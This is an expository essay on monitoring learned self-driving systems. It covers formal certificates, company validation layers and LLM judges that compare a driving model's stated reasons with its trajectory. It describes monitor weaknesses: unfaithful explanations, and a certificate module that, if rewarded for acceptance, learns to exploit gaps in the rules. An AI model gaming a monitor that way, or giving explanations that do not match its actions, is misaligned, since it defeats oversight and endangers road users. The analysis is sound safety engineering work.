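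Agents are much less reliable at writing specifications than at proving them. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested whether formal specifications help agents fix real software problems. Agents solved 85.0% of the problems without specifications and did no better when they wrote their own. When given a correct specification, they solved 94.0% to 96.2%, depending on the verification tool.

People make these mistakes too. In an audit of programs verified in the proof language Lean, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports errors in both the reference specifications and those that the AI model Claude wrote. Claude's specifications more often left out a constraint than stated a wrong one. The 2021 LiDAR rules, which people wrote, also leave out a constraint, because they do not require one stated height for each row.

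### What cheap proof changes

A monitor is still worth having even when proofs are easy to produce, because most of the controller has no specification to prove it against. An agent could prove that the snow filter removes every point with too few neighbours, but this would not show that those points are snow. Richmond noted that a definition of snow independent of the program would be hard to formulate. It would be even harder to write a specification for a neural network that finds pedestrians. The monitor avoids this problem because its rules concern distances and gaps, which engineers can define exactly.

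Designers should now care less about the length of the monitor's program and more about how easily people can review its specification. Moving the sorting to the controller made sense in 2021 because it made the proof almost trivial. Now that proofs take little effort, the monitor could sort the points and calculate the row heights itself. The specification would then need to constrain fewer values from the controller, and the gap involving heights without points would not arise. This change would probably be worthwhile even if the program grew to 200 lines.

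When proofs take little effort, it also becomes practical to verify the whole safety argument. Jackson and colleagues used Z3 only for the lemma about points on a line. An agent could try to prove a single theorem connecting the monitor's code to the absence of an obstacle on the road, including the rows, the projection and the laser beams. The proof could not be completed if a flaw in the six rules let an obstacle through. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took this approach with xv6. Their main theorem describes what can appear on the computer's console, so nobody has to trust the specifications of the kernel's internal parts.

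Such a theorem would also hold for a monitor that rejected every certificate, so engineers would still have to test that good certificates pass. They would also need a mathematical model of the scanner and the road, which is likely to be the hardest part to get right. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the RISC-V organisation's own model of its processors and found a bug in that model during the proof. A model of a LiDAR scanner would also have to describe black paint, wet glass and fog, and only measurements could show whether it was accurate.

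## Getting certificates from learned driving systems

Certified control needs a controller that can supply evidence for the actions it proposes. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their most fundamental assumption was that a logical argument can justify the controller's design. The exception they named was end-to-end learning, in which a single network connects the sensors to the steering, throttle and brakes. Such a network may never calculate lane lines or a list of obstacles, in which case it has no interpretation of the scene to put in a certificate.

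Such systems are now common. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, describing its Alpamayo driving model as trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out". The MIT project tested lane lines from openpilot, whose model has also, since version 0.9.6, directly predicted how sharply the car should turn, according to the release notes *openpilot 0.9.7*. Lane lines from openpilot could therefore pass both lane-line tests while the car steers along a different path.

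A monitor can still compare the proposed steering with certified lines. Suppose the lane is straight and the network proposes a curve with a radius of 250 m. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane would cross the line after about 21 m. The monitor can calculate this distance without information about why the network produced the curve.

The assumption is therefore stricter than some certificates require. A certificate has to be good evidence that an action is safe, but it doesn't have to be the reason the controller chose that action. Richmond's controller uses a short conventional program to select LiDAR points, and that program could also select them for a path proposed by a neural network. Certificates for traffic rules are harder to produce, because no sensor reading is direct evidence that a police officer is waving the car through.

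The term "end-to-end" also covers several designs. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, notes that some authors mean only that the whole system can be trained together, even if it has separate modules. Such a system can still output lane lines and objects for a certificate to use.

### How companies check a learned driver

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but also outputs objects, a map of the road and "signals for trajectory validation". A separate validation layer in the car then checks the proposed trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as independent and AI-based, and says it checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

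The layer probably relies at least partly on the driving model's own outputs, since the 2025 post lists safety validation in the car as one use of the objects and road map. If so, the check could also miss a pedestrian that the model misses. Waymo does not say whether the layer has its own perception, and neither post contains a proof.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned about relying on a single end-to-end system in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". The same concern applies to an AI-based validation layer.

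Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, uses rules it calls invariants. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes software that proposes many trajectories, ranks them and follows the best one, many times a second. It proposes only trajectories the truck can physically drive, and the ranking stage enforces more complex requirements, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives stopping at red lights as another invariant. Urmson expects that without such a framework, developers of pure end-to-end systems will keep adding improvised rules to the output.

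Invariants resemble an acceptance specification because engineers write them in advance. But Bagnell points out that a rule against leaving the roadway requires the system to have a meaningful notion of "roadway". The truck's own software supplies that notion, so if the software misplaces the edge of the road, the truck can satisfy the rule and still drive off the road.

Aurora can at least test each internal prediction separately. If there are 1,000 relevant views of a traffic light and 1,000 arrangements of the surrounding traffic, testing the two separately takes 2,000 cases instead of the million needed to test every combination. Aurora calls its approach "Verifiable AI", but its posts describe testing and analysis, with no formal proof.

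NVIDIA's Halos safety system uses a second system to check its end-to-end driving model. Marco Pavone, who leads the company's research on autonomous vehicles, says in NVIDIA's announcement that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", which means engineers cannot verify the parts one by one and then combine the results. Halos therefore runs a modular system beside the model, with its own perception, prediction and planning (NVIDIA, 2025). The car follows either a validated plan from the model or a fallback plan.

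Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pair of systems in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In a 2026 post, NVIDIA calls the Halos guardrails deterministic and rule-based, and lists perception and automatic emergency braking among them. The company's web page *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers to "independent safety checks".

This is much closer to *Perception Simplex* than to certified control, because the checking side interprets the scene itself. It can catch an obstacle that the learned model has missed, but its perception software becomes part of the trusted base. The MIT project's LiDAR monitor had 32 lines of code. NVIDIA counts 7 million lines of safety-assessed code across Halos, though only some of that code can belong to the checks. Outside assessors have certified NVIDIA's operating system and development process. These certifications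 are useful evidence of careful engineering, but they do not prove that a validated plan is safe.

openpilot has the simplest check. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that none of the software's functional safety depends on the neural network, because a separate layer limits the commands that reach the car. At full steering within those limits, the car takes about 0.9 seconds to move 1 m sideways. That is far enough to leave a 12-foot lane, so safety depends on an attentive driver. According to *openpilot Documentation*, the layer is written in C and has automated tests. It would be a good candidate for formal verification, but the proof would cover only the commands and not whether the road is clear.

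| | What the check covers | Where its information comes from | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Physical limits, traffic laws and collision risk | Probably in part the driving model | Crash statistics for the whole system |
| Aurora | Invariants, such as stopping at red lights | The system's own predictions | Description of the design and testing |
| NVIDIA | Whether to use the model's plan or a fallback | A second system with its own perception | Outside assessments of software and processes |
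| openpilot | Limits on commands to the car | The commands and the driver's inputs | Automated tests |

Jackson and colleagues distinguish between a complete safety argument and a collection of sanity checks, which a failing controller can pass. Judging by what the companies have published, their validation layers are sanity checks, though they may still prevent many crashes. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but one cannot tell from that figure how much the validation layer contributed.

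### Using the driver's stated reasons as evidence

Some learned driving systems now output text explanations of their planned manoeuvres. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model with 10 billion parameters, outputs a short explanation and a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examines whether a monitor could use the explanation as a specification for the trajectory.

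The researchers collected 150 explanations and trajectories from simulated drives and first judged the explanations by hand. A reliable explanation had to match the scene, propose a safe manoeuvre and make logical sense. Only 100 of the 150 met all three criteria. Most of the others failed because the scene did not support them. One referred to a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Explanations for keeping to a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes.

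Even when the explanation was reliable, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre in 26 of 100 cases. Such a mismatch is a useful warning sign, since seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched their explanations (3%).

To detect mismatches automatically, Yu and colleagues used another learned model, a judge, to score how well the explanation and trajectory agree. They first described the trajectory to the judge using only raw waypoints (positions with speeds and accelerations), then added the car's position relative to the lane.

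One example shows why the judge needs lane information. Alpamayo's explanation was that the car would nudge left to avoid a rubbish bin. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left, which matched the explanation. But the road curved right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading. Given only the raw waypoints, the judge wrongly reported a mismatch.

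The researchers compared the monitors by their F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real mismatches that the monitor catches:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

The best monitor raised 21 correct alarms (*TP*) and 4 false alarms (*FP*), and missed 5 mismatches (*FN*). Its precision was 84% and its recall 81%. Its F1 score, 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), was 42/51, or 0.82.

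| Monitor | Correct alarms, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no judge | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, raw waypoints | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane position | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with lane position | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane position | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |

Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did better with lane positions than a frontier model did without them, so good evidence mattered more here than a powerful model. A monitor that raised an alarm every time would be useless in a car, but it would score 0.41, slightly more than the fixed rules.

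### Why a learned judge is not a verified monitor

A learned judge has only a prompt and a scoring guide, so there is no exact acceptance specification to verify. For example, Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at 0.02 to 0.06 m/s. An exact rule would state the speed below which a car counts as stopped, and engineers could debate and change that number.

An F1 of 0.82 is also far too low for use in a car. The best monitor raised false alarms for 4 of 74 matching trajectories, about 5%. Alpamayo produces ten plans a second, so at that rate the monitor would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised precision from 58% to 88% but reduced recall from 88% to 60%.

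Most of the judges were too slow as well. Qwen3.5-4B typically took about 30 seconds. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 117 m. Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took about a tenth of a second but was less accurate.

The main weakness is that the explanation and the trajectory come from the same model, and faster, more accurate judges would not remove it. If the model fails to detect a stalled truck, it could generate an explanation that it will keep to the lane because the road is clear, then drive straight on, and the explanation would match the trajectory. A certificate would need signed readings that show the road is clear.

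The judges were also tested only on explanations that people had already found reliable, and nobody does this screening in a car. The full set of 150 had 17 unsafe trajectories, 8 of them with unreliable explanations, so the test left out almost half of the unsafe trajectories.

A model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its decision. Yu and colleagues cite a study of Alpamayo models in which further training often improved the trajectories while the explanations stayed the same or got worse.

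Engineers could make better use of the finding about lane positions by replacing the free-text explanation with a choice from a fixed list of manoeuvres. "Nudge left" could then mean that the car moves at least 30 cm to the left relative to the lane centre. In the rubbish bin example, the car moves 1.5 m. A small program could check the movement without a judge. The poor score of the fixed rules is only weak evidence against this idea, because they had to interpret free text and did not use lane positions.

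### Temporal logic over learned representations

Another approach keeps the formal rules but applies them to a neural network's internal representation of an image. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content should have embeddings that are close together.

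An engineer defines a condition by supplying reference images. The condition holds if

distance(*z*, *g*) ≤ ε

where *z* is the embedding of the current image, *g* is the closest reference embedding and ε is a threshold. The usual operators, such as *always* and *until*, then combine these conditions into rules about sequences of events.

In one example, a robot's gripper must not be holding an object, and the reference images show it empty. Four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from the reference images, and the threshold is 0.409. The last image, in which the gripper has grasped the object, exceeds the threshold, so the monitor reports a violation.

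Engineers could easily verify the code that compares distances and applies the temporal operators, but this would prove only that the embeddings satisfy the formula. The proof implies something about the road only if the encoder reliably places dangerous scenes on the correct side of the threshold. Inspecting the formula cannot confirm this, so the encoder and the reference images become part of the trusted base.

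Kapoor and colleagues set the thresholds with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Suppose engineers collect 99 images in which a condition holds and set the threshold at the 95th smallest distance. A new image in which the condition holds will then fall within the threshold at least 95% of the time if it is exchangeable with the others, meaning that it comes from the same distribution and the order of the images makes no difference.

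Driving data can easily break this assumption. Images from the first snowfall of winter are not exchangeable with images collected in summer, and neighbouring frames of a video are too similar to count as separate examples. The method would also need over 700 million examples to guarantee an error rate as low as 1.4 wrong rejections in a billion, the target calculated earlier for a robotaxi fleet. To limit wrong acceptances, engineers would need a similarly large collection of dangerous scenes.

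The monitors matched the true state of the scene well in experiments on robot manipulation and navigation. The method is therefore promising for conditions that are hard to define with measurements, but its guarantee is statistical and depends on the examples.

### Training a certificate producer or certifying less

Developers who want certificates from a learned driving system have two main options. They can train a separate module to assemble the evidence from the system's proposed trajectory and the sensor data. Or they can limit certificates to a few properties that a conventional program can support, such as whether the path is clear.

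A separate module would be most useful for lane lines and objects, which are hard to find without learning. It could stay outside the trusted base, because the monitor would check its output. But the monitor can only catch errors that the acceptance specification rules out. If developers reward the module whenever the monitor accepts a certificate, it may learn to exploit gaps in the rules, for example by submitting row heights without points or forcing the lane lines to be parallel. Such a module would help developers find gaps before release, but the version in the car should learn from correctly labelled scenes.

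The module's interpretation may also differ from the driver's. If the module finds the correct lane but the driver heads for the exit, certified lane lines protect the car only if the monitor also checks that the trajectory stays between them. Safe trajectories may also not get a certificate in time, as the indoor robot trial illustrated.

Limiting certificates to a clear path avoids most of these problems. A program like Richmond's could select LiDAR points along any proposed trajectory, including a curved one. At 20 m/s, Alpamayo's 6.4-second trajectory is 128 m long, but the certificate would have to cover only the 40 m the car needs to stop, plus a margin for delays. The car would need a LiDAR scanner even if its driving model used only cameras.

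The main drawback is that checking for a clear path leaves out much of what matters for safety. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are still open. The right response may be to turn around, but a certificate for driving past the vehicle would still be accepted. A car approaching a red light could also have a valid certificate until a crossing vehicle entered its path, by which time it might be too late to stop.

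Clear-path certificates still seem the better place to start. Unlike evidence from test miles, the argument for a clear path doesn't depend on the driving network, so it remains valid after retraining. Developers can add trained modules later for properties with strong acceptance tests. For red lights and hand signals, they will probably have to keep relying on learned checks and measure how often those checks fail.

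Aurora's method of ranking several trajectories could reduce needless stops under either option. The learned driver would propose perhaps ten trajectories, and the certificate program would try to support each in order of rank. The car would follow the first that the monitor accepted and brake only if all ten failed.
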